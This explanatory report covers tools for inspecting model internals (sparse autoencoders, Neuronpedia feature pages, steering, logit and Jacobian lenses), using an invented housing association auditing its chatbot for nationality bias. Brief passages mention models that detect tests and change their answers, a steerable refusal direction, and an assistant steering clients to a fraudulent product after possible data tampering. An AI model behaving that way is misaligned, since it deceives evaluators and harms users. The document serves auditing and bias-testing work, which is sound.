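# Tools for inspecting and auditing the internals of AI models, and their use by organisations without research staff

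## What there is to see inside a model, and who wants to look

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Ordinary testing scores only the model's answers to questions. Interpretability tools record the numbers the model calculates along the way and help people interpret them, for example through a searchable catalogue of patterns, a diagram of the steps behind one answer, or a rough translation of an intermediate state into words. Some tools also let the user change these numbers and see how this affects the answer. Much of this work now concerns large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

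Testing a model from outside is quick and cheap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it essential in practice but lists ways it can mislead. Test questions end up in training data, which inflates the scores. Two models can give the same answers by different methods, one of which is a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Some models also detect signs of a test and change their responses.

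Researchers built most of the tools for other researchers. Before designing a version for beginners, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, reviewed the main families of tools and judged that they all assumed technical expertise. People outside research also want models examined. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reports demand for this in mergers, restructurings and the vetting of suppliers, as well as for legal compliance. Some of this demand will come from non-specialist organisations, which use or buy AI systems but employ no machine-learning researchers.

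In an invented example, a housing association with 60 staff uses a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about repairs, rent and complaints. The chatbot is built on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers fixed by training that determine how a model turns input into output. "Open-weight" means the developer has published them, so anyone with the hardware can run and inspect the model. The association's board wants to know whether the chatbot treats tenants differently depending on their nationality.

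The association is imaginary, but real ones are in a similar position. Bridgewater Housing Association has put a chatbot called Ask Myra on its website to answer questions about repairs, bills, damp and anti-social behaviour, according to Scottish Housing News' *Bridgewater launches AI chatbot to support customers*. Service Insights' *Aspirations and Applications of AI in Social Housing* (2025) drew on 220 survey responses and 50 interviews at ten English associations. Data Centre Solutions' *Bridging the AI gap in social housing* reports that 31.1% of respondents used AI tools and 20.2% consistently trusted the accuracy of AI.

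### From a tenant's message to the next word

Suppose a tenant types, "I moved here from Poland in March and my boiler has broken." The software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text in different places. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft and colleagues note. The software then replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in training. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model the same size as the association's, the list has 5,376 entries, according to a configuration file posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models.

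The lists now pass through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma 3 27B. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text (never later ones), which is how the state at "boiler" can come to depend on "Poland". A feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their result to what was already there, a step that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

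$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the list at one position after layer $\ell$. Such a list, at one layer and one position, is an activation. The running state that the layers keep adding to is the residual stream. Because the layers only ever add, the state at any depth equals the token's original list plus everything that the layers below have contributed, and researchers can therefore ask what each part put in.

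After the last layer, one more step turns the final state into a score for every token the model knows, about 262,000 of them in Gemma 3 according to Google's *Gemma explained*:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the final list $h_L$. $W_U$ is a table of weights with one row per token, and a token scores highly when its row matches the rescaled list. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The software picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the stack again for the next one, so a reply of a hundred words takes at least a hundred runs.

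### Why the numbers mean nothing as they stand

When Gemma 3 27B processes a 200-token message, its layers produce about 67 million numbers in the residual stream (62 layers × 5,376 numbers per token × 200 tokens). Handling that many numbers is inconvenient, but the worse problem is that they have no labels. Developers choose how a model learns but don't decide what each number comes to represent.

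A particular entry, say the 1,204th, usually doesn't stand for a single concept such as nationality. Researchers have found some units with single meanings, but more often a unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues explain that the residual stream poses a further obstacle because no operation there singles out individual entries. One could rotate the whole coordinate system, changing all the numbers, and preserve the computation. A single entry therefore gives little information without the others.

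Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions, and look for directions in that space that stand for concepts. To measure how much of a concept an activation contains, they multiply the activation and the concept's direction entry by entry and add up the products. In three dimensions, for example, an activation of (2, −1, 3) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. If the direction does stand for the concept, adding it to the activation should push the model's output towards that concept, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Researchers call this steering.

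A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept or pattern. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an introduction for lay readers, gives the example of a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for which a model might draw on features for Shakespeare, literature and nature.

A model may have far more features than dimensions. A space of 5,376 dimensions has room for only 5,376 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these extra directions to represent features, which would also explain why single units respond to unrelated things. The usual tool for separating the features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large list.

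All this rests on assumptions that Barez and colleagues describe as not yet rigorously proven. Researchers have found many directions that track a concept and can be used to steer the output, which supports the assumptions. But some information lies along curves or across several interacting dimensions, so no single direction captures it. Units that respond to several concepts don't prove superposition either, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own.

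Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the survey cautions that the model may also hold refusal in other forms that nobody has located. Likewise, a search for nationality may find one direction but only part of what is there, and finding none would not show that the model ignores where a tenant comes from.

### Representing, using and behaving

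Suppose the association finds a nationality feature that responds strongly to the message about Poland. That shows the model *represents* nationality, meaning the information is present in its activations and can be read out, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. The finding is almost no evidence of unfair treatment, because we should expect a useful model to represent nationality. A model that could not register "Poland" would be useless to a tenant asking how to transfer a Polish driving licence.

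A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes 2021 experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and measured what the model could still do. How well the probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much the model's performance depended on it. Later researchers added that the test isolates a property's effect only if the removal takes out all of that property and nothing unrelated.

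Another way to test whether a model uses the information in an activation is to replace that activation with one from a different run. Given the words "The Colosseum is in the city of", Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct continues with "Rome". When Lincroft and colleagues replaced one activation at layer 20 with its counterpart from a run about the Eiffel Tower, the model continued with "Paris". The answer therefore depended on information in that activation. They note that this result holds for one layer, one position and one pair of sentences, and that the same information may also be elsewhere in the model.

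A chatbot can use a tenant's nationality without being unfair, for example when the tenant asks which identity documents to bring. The board fears that the chatbot will use nationality in other ways, such as by answering some tenants curtly about a boiler or failing to pass on their complaints.

That question is about how the model will behave with the tenants who write to it, and staff can investigate it directly without inspecting the model's internals. They have good reason to send pairs of messages that differ only in the stated nationality and compare the replies.

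- *Poli-Bias* (2026) applied this kind of comparison to questions about international conflicts. Stating a nationality changed the answers by an average of roughly 2 to 4 points on a 15-point scale, depending on the model, but rarely in a consistent direction. In the one model with a statistically significant overall shift, Qwen3.5-397B, 21% of the pairs moved towards the user's country and 9% away from it. An average taken over all tenants could hide differences of that sort.
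- *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced nationalities with typical names. On questions whose context did not settle the answer, GPT-4o kept 68% of its error rate and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 76%. Deleting the nationality field from tenants' records would not be enough if their names remain.

Neither study concerned housing, and a chatbot that answers questions about boilers may do better or worse. The closest work to the association's problem is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), on hiring. Instructions against bias had seemed to work in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial groups or between men and women. This testing looked only at the models' outputs. The researchers then reduced the differences from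 inside the models by locating the directions for race and gender in the activations and neutralising them, which brought the differences below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The study did not cover nationality, but one of the models tested, Gemma-2 27B, is the same size as the association's.

Paired messages still cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Barez and colleagues point out that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and they see a role for internal analysis there. This does not mean that internal analysis can certify behaviour. They also warn that an explanation may capture only one of several mechanisms, and that correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour it produces. For the board, a clean result from internal analysis would be a reason to test further with messages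 and could not replace that testing.

### Who gets to see what

How much of this an organisation can investigate depends on its access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual terms. An inspector with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the inspector read or change the model's weights and activations. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each chosen token. Another arrangement lets an inspector run any procedure on the model without being able to copy it.

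Access to documents and staff is separate from all of these. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access, and it can include training data, source code, the developer's own test results and technical help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds interviews with employees and board members, internal process documents, users' complaints and seats at meetings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also treats information about a model as distinct from access to it, because an evaluator may have a lot of one and little of the other.

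The buyer of a closed commercial model usually has black-box access, whatever documents the developer publishes, and its own records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a financial firm whose purchased AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its logs, its instructions to the assistant and the documents the assistant retrieved. It cannot inspect the model itself, so only the provider can check whether tampered training data caused the problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this position "grey-box" and consider it the most common in practice. It does not include access to activations, so tools for reading internals can help the firm only if the provider runs them.

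Users of an open-weight model have white-box access once they download it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek among the releases that users can evaluate for themselves. The download does not include the developer's documents or access to its staff, and the training data often stays private. The housing association can therefore inspect everything the model computes but may still have no way to learn why the model came to work that way.

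Two things limit that freedom. If a supplier has trained the chatbot further on housing enquiries, its weights will differ from the published ones, and the association will need the supplier's copy. The chatbot's answers to tenants also depend partly on its standing instructions and the policy documents it retrieves. Inspecting the weights will not reveal either of these.

The choice of model can make inspection easier. For some open-weight models, researchers have already done the expensive work of training sparse autoencoders and have published dictionaries, the full lists of features that the autoencoders learned. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists such dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemma 3 in sizes up to 27 billion parameters. The set that *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used for Gemma 3 27B has 16,384 features for each layer, or about a million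 in all. If the association had picked Gemma, its staff could start with a published dictionary.

| Category | What it examines | Access it needs | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Replies to chosen messages | Black-box | Anyone who can write the messages |
| Feature browsers and published dictionaries | Features at particular layers, with short labels and example texts | White-box to build; only a web browser to search | Researchers build them, anyone can search them |
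| Tools that trace or translate a computation | The steps behind one answer, or an intermediate state put into words | White-box, on one's own machine or through a hosted service | Mostly researchers; a few versions are for beginners |
| Probes and steering | Whether one property is present, or what changing a direction does to the output | White-box | People with machine-learning training |
| Commercial platforms | Depends on the product: logs and replies, or activations as well | Black-box for the former, white-box for the latter | A vendor, or the customer's technical staff |
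| Outside auditors | Whatever the developer opens to them: replies, internals, documents, staff | Any combination, by agreement | Specialist firms, academics and government institutes |

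## Feature browsers and published feature dictionaries

If the housing association's chatbot runs on Gemma 3 27B, its staff can look up the model's features without writing code by using a feature browser, a website where people can search features and their labels, read the texts that trigger them and test them on new text. One such site, Neuronpedia, hosts dictionaries from many research groups. Its *Introduction* describes a public database with free tools that need no setup and no GPU, the kind of processor that usually runs large models. Most of the features on the site come from sparse autoencoders or close relatives of them, so it helps to know how a sparse autoencoder works before reading a feature's page.

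### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $h$, with one entry per feature and zeros almost everywhere. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in 2024 by a company that specialises in interpretability, gives the two halves as

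$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. Multiplying a row by the activation, as the previous section did with a single direction, gives a first estimate of how much of that feature the activation contains. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each estimate up or down, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ contains one direction per feature. These directions are the features, and together they make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in $h$ and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

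Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Training adjusts its weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible over a large collection of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a constant $\beta$ times the sum of the entries of $h$, so every feature the autoencoder uses adds to the loss.

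As an example, an activation with two entries, $x = (3, 4)$, can be encoded with a dictionary of three features whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so its first estimates are 3, 4 and 5. Adding biases of −3.5, −4.5 and −0.2 gives −0.5, −0.5 and 4.8, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving $h = (0, 0, 4.8)$. The decoder multiplies 4.8 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.88, 3.84), which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.48, so the total loss is 0.52.

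The code (3, 4, 0) would have rebuilt the activation exactly, but its penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. The slightly inaccurate code with one feature has a lower total loss, so training moves towards it. With $\beta = 0$, the exact code would have the lower loss, and nothing would push the autoencoder towards using few features.

The larger of the common dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 features, or 49 for every entry in an activation. The usual measure of sparsity is $L_0$, the average number of features active at a token. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the Google DeepMind team that trained the Gemma dictionaries, gives three settings: "small" (10 to 20 active features), "medium" (30 to 60) and "big" (90 to 150). At the medium setting, over 99.9% of the features are zero for any given token.

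Goodfire noticed that its dictionary often contains near-duplicate features that respond to similar text, because two similar features at half strength receive the same penalty as one at full strength. The encoder in the Gemma dictionaries instead applies JumpReLU, which sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the example above, thresholds of 4.5 and no biases would give (0, 0, 5) and a perfect reconstruction. The Gemma penalty depends on how many features are active rather than how strongly, and a further penalty prevents features that are active on a large share of all tokens.

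The Gemma dictionaries also use Matryoshka training, named after the nested dolls. *Beyond a Bag of Features* explains that the autoencoder trains at several widths at once. A small group of features has to rebuild the activation alone, and so does each larger group that contains it. This reduces feature absorption, a fault in which a narrow feature takes over cases that belong to a broad one. If a "Poland" feature absorbed its cases from a "European countries" feature, the broad feature would stay at zero for a tenant from Poland, and anyone watching only that feature would miss the tenant.

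A reconstruction is never perfect, and whatever the autoencoder fails to capture has no feature and no page in the browser. Goodfire measures how much this matters by inserting the reconstruction into the running model:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{l_{\text{SAE}} - l}{l_{\text{ablated}} - l}$$

Here $l$ is the model's normal loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. $l_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the activation is replaced by the reconstruction, and $l_{\text{ablated}}$ is its loss when the activation is replaced by zeros. If $l$, $l_{\text{SAE}}$ and $l_{\text{ablated}}$ were 2.0, 2.3 and 5.0, the result would be 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.1. Lower is better, despite the name.

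The training text also affects which features a dictionary contains. Goodfire first trained on ordinary web text and got interesting features, but they worked less well in a chat application. It suspects that many features governing the style of a reply are active on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which web text does not contain. A dictionary made for the chat version of the model is therefore a better choice for inspecting a chatbot.

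### How features get their labels

A newly trained feature is a numbered direction in the model's activations and has no label yet. To find out what it responds to, researchers run a large collection of texts through the model and the encoder and record where each feature is active and how strongly. For the Gemma 3 27B dictionaries, Neuronpedia used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, about 122 million tokens in total, from two collections of chatbot conversations. The site keeps the passages with the strongest activations, and another AI model reads some of this material and writes a label.

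Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* documents one labelling method. The labelling model receives the 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations, the token where each activation peaked, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. It must then label the feature with a phrase of 3 to 20 words. Neuronpedia recommends the method for capable models because it gives few instructions and relies on the model's intelligence.

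The site used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, to label the features of Gemma 3 27B, and some of the labels are unusable. One feature is labelled "M", apparently because of the word "Monogamy" in a text. Another is labelled "study what". A third has Gemini's lengthy reasoning in its label field. Many other labels look sensible, such as "browser developer tools" and "legal representation".

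Sensible labels for the same feature can also disagree. One feature from layer 2 of Gemma 3 27B has four labels on Neuronpedia: "oakland", "Oak", "words starting with O", and a longer one about proper nouns, particularly place names. Gemini generated the first and Claude Haiku 4.5 generated the others, using three different methods. Someone searching for features about places might find this one or miss it, depending on which label the search matches.

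To label features, Goodfire showed Claude passages from the whole range of activation strengths as well as the strongest ones. The labels were still poor for many of the most influential features, because these are often active on punctuation or special tokens. Claude described the punctuation and missed the information about the context that the model being studied had stored there. Goodfire suggested labelling features by the effects of changing them.

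THU-KEG's *SAEVerbalizer-27B*, released in August 2026, labels a feature from its direction rather than from a few example texts. It is a modified copy of Gemma 3 27B, trained on 48,000 pairs to describe features in words. Its software adds the feature's direction to the residual stream at layer 16, and the model then generates a description.

Publishers use AI models to label features because there are too many for people to label by hand. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Publishers can also score labels automatically. Goodfire gave a model a label and some passages, and counted how often the model picked the passage on which the feature was active. The Gemma 3 27B pages often have no score, so visitors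 have to check those labels themselves.

### Inside one Neuronpedia page

Feature 141630 in the layer-16 dictionary for Gemma 3 27B has the label "the concept of drift". Its Neuronpedia page has the following panels.

| Panel | What it contains | For this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | The label, with the method and model that produced it | "the concept of drift", by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
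| Configuration | The exact dictionary | Gemma Scope 2, chat version of the model, residual stream after layer 16, about 262,000 features, medium sparsity |
| Prompts and dataset | The texts on which the page is based | 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from LMSYS and OpenAssistant |
| Positive logits | Output tokens that the direction promotes most | "drifted", "drifts" and "driftwood", among others |
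| Negative logits | Output tokens that it suppresses most | "0", "for", "s", "are" and other short tokens |
| Activation density | The share of tokens on which the feature is active | 0.004% |

A density of 0.004% means that the feature was active on about 5,000 of the 122 million tokens, which is consistent with a rare concept. A feature active on a tenth of all tokens would more likely track something like grammar or position.

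Logits are the model's scores for possible next tokens. The site fills the two logit panels by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output table, $W_U$. The result only partly supports the label. Three of the ten most promoted tokens contain "drift". The rest include a Japanese particle (which ties with "drifted" for first place), a Hebrew letter, a Turkish verb and "carbur", the beginning of "carburettor". This may be partly because the calculation skips the more than 40 layers after layer 16, all of which could change the direction's effect on the output.

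Feature pages also list the passages that activate the feature most strongly and link to the features with the most similar directions. Visitors can vote on a label, propose their own, leave comments and collect features in lists, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains. The most useful part for a sceptical reader is a box for testing the feature on any text. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site's 2024 launch post, calls such tests crucial because the passages with the strongest activations can be misleading.

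To test whether a feature labelled "the concept of drift" tracks the concept or only the word, a user could enter three sentences that contain the word, such as "The boat drifted out to sea", "Snow drifted against the door" and "House prices have drifted down", and one that describes drifting without it, such as "The boat had no anchor and the current slowly carried it away". If the feature is active on the first three and not on the last, it probably tracks the word and its label is too broad. Entering "She collects driftwood" would show whether the feature responds even when nothing is moving.

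Pages from other dictionaries can be based on far less text. One page on Neuronpedia is based on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens. The feature on that page promotes the token "drift", but its label is "terms related to audio calibration and measurement variations", so a search of labels for "drift" could easily miss it.

### Steering a model with a feature

Steering lets staff check whether a feature can affect the model's replies. Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes how the user chooses a model, searches for a feature, sets its strength with a slider and sends a message. The normal and steered models then reply side by side. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) opens with an example in which the normal model says it has no personal preferences, while the model with "pirate" features turned up says it enjoys plundering.

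The site offers three ways of changing the activation. The previous section measured an activation of (2, −1, 3) against a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) and got 3.6. With those numbers, the methods work as follows:

- Simple addition, the default, adds the direction multiplied by the chosen strength. A strength of 2 gives (3.2, −1, 4.6), which measures 5.6 along the direction.
- Orthogonal decomposition multiplies only the part of the activation that lies along the direction. A strength of 0 gives (−0.16, −1, 0.12), which measures 0, so that part has gone.
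- A projection cap limits how far the activation can go along the direction. A cap of 3 gives (1.64, −1, 2.52), which measures 3.

Orthogonal decomposition at a strength of zero is the best method for testing what the chatbot would do without a nationality feature. The default method with a negative strength subtracts a fixed amount whether or not the feature is present. At a strength of −5, the example activation would measure −1.4, a value that might never occur in normal use.

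Goodfire's demo worked through the autoencoder instead. It changed one entry of $h$, ran the decoder again and added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to capture:

$$\tilde{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde{h} + b_{\text{dec}} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (\tilde{h}_i - h_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of the feature and $h_i$ and $\tilde{h}_i$ are its old and new values. The second form follows because the decoder only multiplies and adds, so everything except that one feature cancels out. The method is therefore a form of simple addition in which the strength takes account of how active the feature already was. Goodfire also kept changes within the highest value seen in its example texts, in either direction. Neuronpedia users can do something similar by comparing their slider setting with the strongest activations on the feature's page.

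Goodfire reports that steering with some features changes the output reliably, while steering with others that look very similar does little or nothing. It guesses that a concept can be spread over several layers, but the autoencoder covers only one of them. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but suppressing it often took several, perhaps because near-duplicates remained or later layers restored what was missing. So if an association turned off one nationality feature and the replies did not change, it could not conclude that nationality has no effect on them.

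### Which models have dictionaries

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025 and said it was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. It covers the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that a surge of research on complex, multi-step behaviour prompted the release.

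Every layer has dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. These have 16,000 or 262,000 features and low or high sparsity. Four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model) have more options, including medium sparsity and up to a million features. In Gemma 3 27B, these depths correspond to layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262,000 features and medium sparsity for most people who want to find features connected to a behaviour. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the documentation for one of the smaller chat models, gives similar advice. The recommended setting is available for only four of the 62 layers in the association's model. The announcement also says that the team no longer prioritises basic research on sparse autoencoders, though the team hopes the dictionaries will be useful to others.

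Other groups have published dictionaries for other models, usually with narrower coverage:

| Model | Publisher | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, chat version | Goodfire | Layer 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | OpenMOSS team, Fudan University | Dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, chat versions | Andy Arditi | Seven layers of each model, from 3 to 27 |
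| Gemma 2 27B | Google DeepMind | Pages on Neuronpedia for layers 10, 22 and 34 |

Neuronpedia added Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. The same update added Arditi's dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss open-weight models. Goodfire's earlier demo for Llama 3 8B, which used layer 19, is no longer available. Goodfire withdrew support for the demo and its programming interface in February 2026.

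Dictionaries for newer models come mostly from individual researchers. Neuronpedia's home page lists dictionaries for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 by David Chanin, for Qwen 3 by Adam Karvonen, and for Olmo 3 by Chanin and Bartosz Cywinski. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has published its own set, Qwen Scope. The list gives only names and publishers, so a user has to open each release to see which layers it covers. A model can also appear on the site without a dictionary named for it, as DeepSeek V4 Flash does.

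The most serious gap is that customers of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will find no feature dictionary for the closed model they use, because training one requires activations that outsiders cannot record. They could study an open-weight model's features instead, but they would learn little about the closed model, which was trained differently.

Published dictionaries also don't cover an organisation's own fine-tuned version of a model. If the association's supplier had trained the chatbot further, the published dictionary would still run, because the activations would be the same size. But some directions might have shifted, and anything the model had newly learned would have no feature. Google DeepMind adapted every dictionary for a base model to the corresponding chat model, which suggests that further training matters. The supplier could do the same for its version if it has the staff and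 hardware.

### Neuronpedia in late 2026

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. In an early version, the public labelled neurons by playing a video game. Lin reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that players submitted over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. He closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and turned to supporting researchers more broadly.

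Neuronpedia's code has been open source since 31 March 2025. Anyone can run a private copy with their own model and dictionary, so a supplier could use one to make the features of a fine-tuned model searchable. The public site has grown from 11 models at that time to about 40. It covers more than 64 million features for Gemma 3 alone, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, had new posts in August and October 2026.

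Decode Research runs the site. Its supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The site's stated purpose is to speed up interpretability research, and most of it assumes familiarity with that research, although the subtitle of Lin's announcement describes the tools as being for "absolutely everyone". Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the demonstration page for Gemma 3 27B, links newcomers to an older demonstration based on Gemma 2.

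Neuronpedia still offers its public API, which lets programs run searches and tests. One version of the site's menu in autumn 2026 had no link to it, but the documentation still describes it and gives example code. According to Neuronpedia's software page, some functions need a key, which is free on registration. The documentation lists a limit of 240 steering requests an hour. When the site introduced batch requests for Llama 3.3 70B, each could contain up to four prompts of 256 tokens, which would be too short for many chatbots' standing instructions.

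Organisations handling personal data should read Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* first. When a user searches with a text or steers a model, the site saves the results so that the page loads faster next time. Other users can see them only if someone shares the link. The site does not save one-off tests of a single feature. It offers no warranty or guarantee that anything on it works correctly. Staff should keep tenants' real messages off the site, and can easily write similar ones to test instead.

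### What the housing association could look up

Staff could start by searching the labels for terms such as "nationality", "immigration", "Polish" and "foreign names". This takes minutes and gives a list of candidates, but it depends on the wording of the labels, which may never have been checked. Finding nothing proves very little, because the feature may have a bad label, the relevant information may be divided among several features or lie at another layer, or the autoencoder may have missed it.

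Searching with a text does not rely on labels to find features. Staff would enter "I moved here from Poland in March and my boiler has broken" and get the features that are most active on it. A more detailed version on Neuronpedia lists the top features for each token and can filter out those that are active too often to be informative. Staff could then repeat the search with "Leeds" in place of "Poland" and compare the two lists.

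The word "Poland" will almost certainly activate a feature related to Poland. The lists for "boiler" and for the end of the message are more interesting, since the model may have carried information about the tenant to those positions. If a feature labelled "visa and residence status" were active at the end of the message mentioning Poland but not at the end of the other one, that would suggest the model had connected the tenant with immigration, although the message was about a repair.

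Staff would first have to test that feature on other messages, such as one from a British tenant asking about a relative's visa, one from a Polish tenant who doesn't mention visas, and one signed with a Polish name that mentions no country. If the feature were active in all three, it would respond to something broader than its label. If the label seemed accurate, they could remove the feature by steering and compare the replies, with the temperature set to 0 so that the model always picks its most likely token. Testing sixty messages at four steering strengths each would use the full hourly allowance of 240 requests.

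A changed reply would show that the direction can influence what this model writes, but not that the chatbot treats Polish tenants worse, because the change might be harmless or appear only at strengths that never occur in normal use. The test would also use the published Gemma 3 27B, without the supplier's fine-tuning or the association's policy documents.

The feature helps staff choose what to test next. Someone comparing replies to Polish and British tenants might never think of residence status. Having seen the feature, staff could write pairs of messages that mention a visa, settled status or a recent move from abroad, send them to the chatbot that tenants use and compare the replies.

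## Tools that trace or translate a model's computation

If the housing association's staff find that a residence-status feature is active at the end of a message about a broken boiler, they still don't know which words activated it or whether later layers use it to produce the reply. The feature's page doesn't show this, because it summarises how the feature behaves over thousands of texts, not how the model processes this one message.

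Researchers have four main kinds of tool for tracing how a model processes one message. Lenses list the words most strongly associated with an intermediate state. Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another to test whether the answer changes. Circuit tracing diagrams the steps that lead to one output token. Translators are language models trained to describe activations in sentences.

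### Lenses

The logit lens takes the state after an earlier layer $\ell$ and applies the step that normally turns only the final state into scores for tokens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

The user types a prompt and gets a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell lists the tokens that would score highest if the model stopped at that layer. Lincroft and colleagues note that the early columns often contain odd or unrelated words. The later columns converge on the final answer. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may have dropped off the list by layer 20, and information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

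The logit lens needs no training, since $W_U$ is already part of the model, but it assumes that directions mean the same thing in every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model and less so in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the differences between layers.

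A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. The researchers calculated these tables for many positions in 1,000 prompts and took the average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the earlier state and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The lens multiplies the state by this average table before applying the model's output step:

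$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

In a made-up example with two dimensions, the row of $W_U$ for "web" is (1, 0), the row for "spider" is (0, 1), and the state is (2, 1). Without the rescaling, the logit lens scores "web" 2 and "spider" 1. If $J_\ell$ has the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.5), multiplying the state by it gives (0.5, 2.3), and "spider" now scores higher. The later layers of this toy model would usually turn such a state into text about spiders, but the logit lens ignores those layers. For a model with Gemma 3 27B's dimensions, $J_\ell$ would have about 29 million entries per layer.

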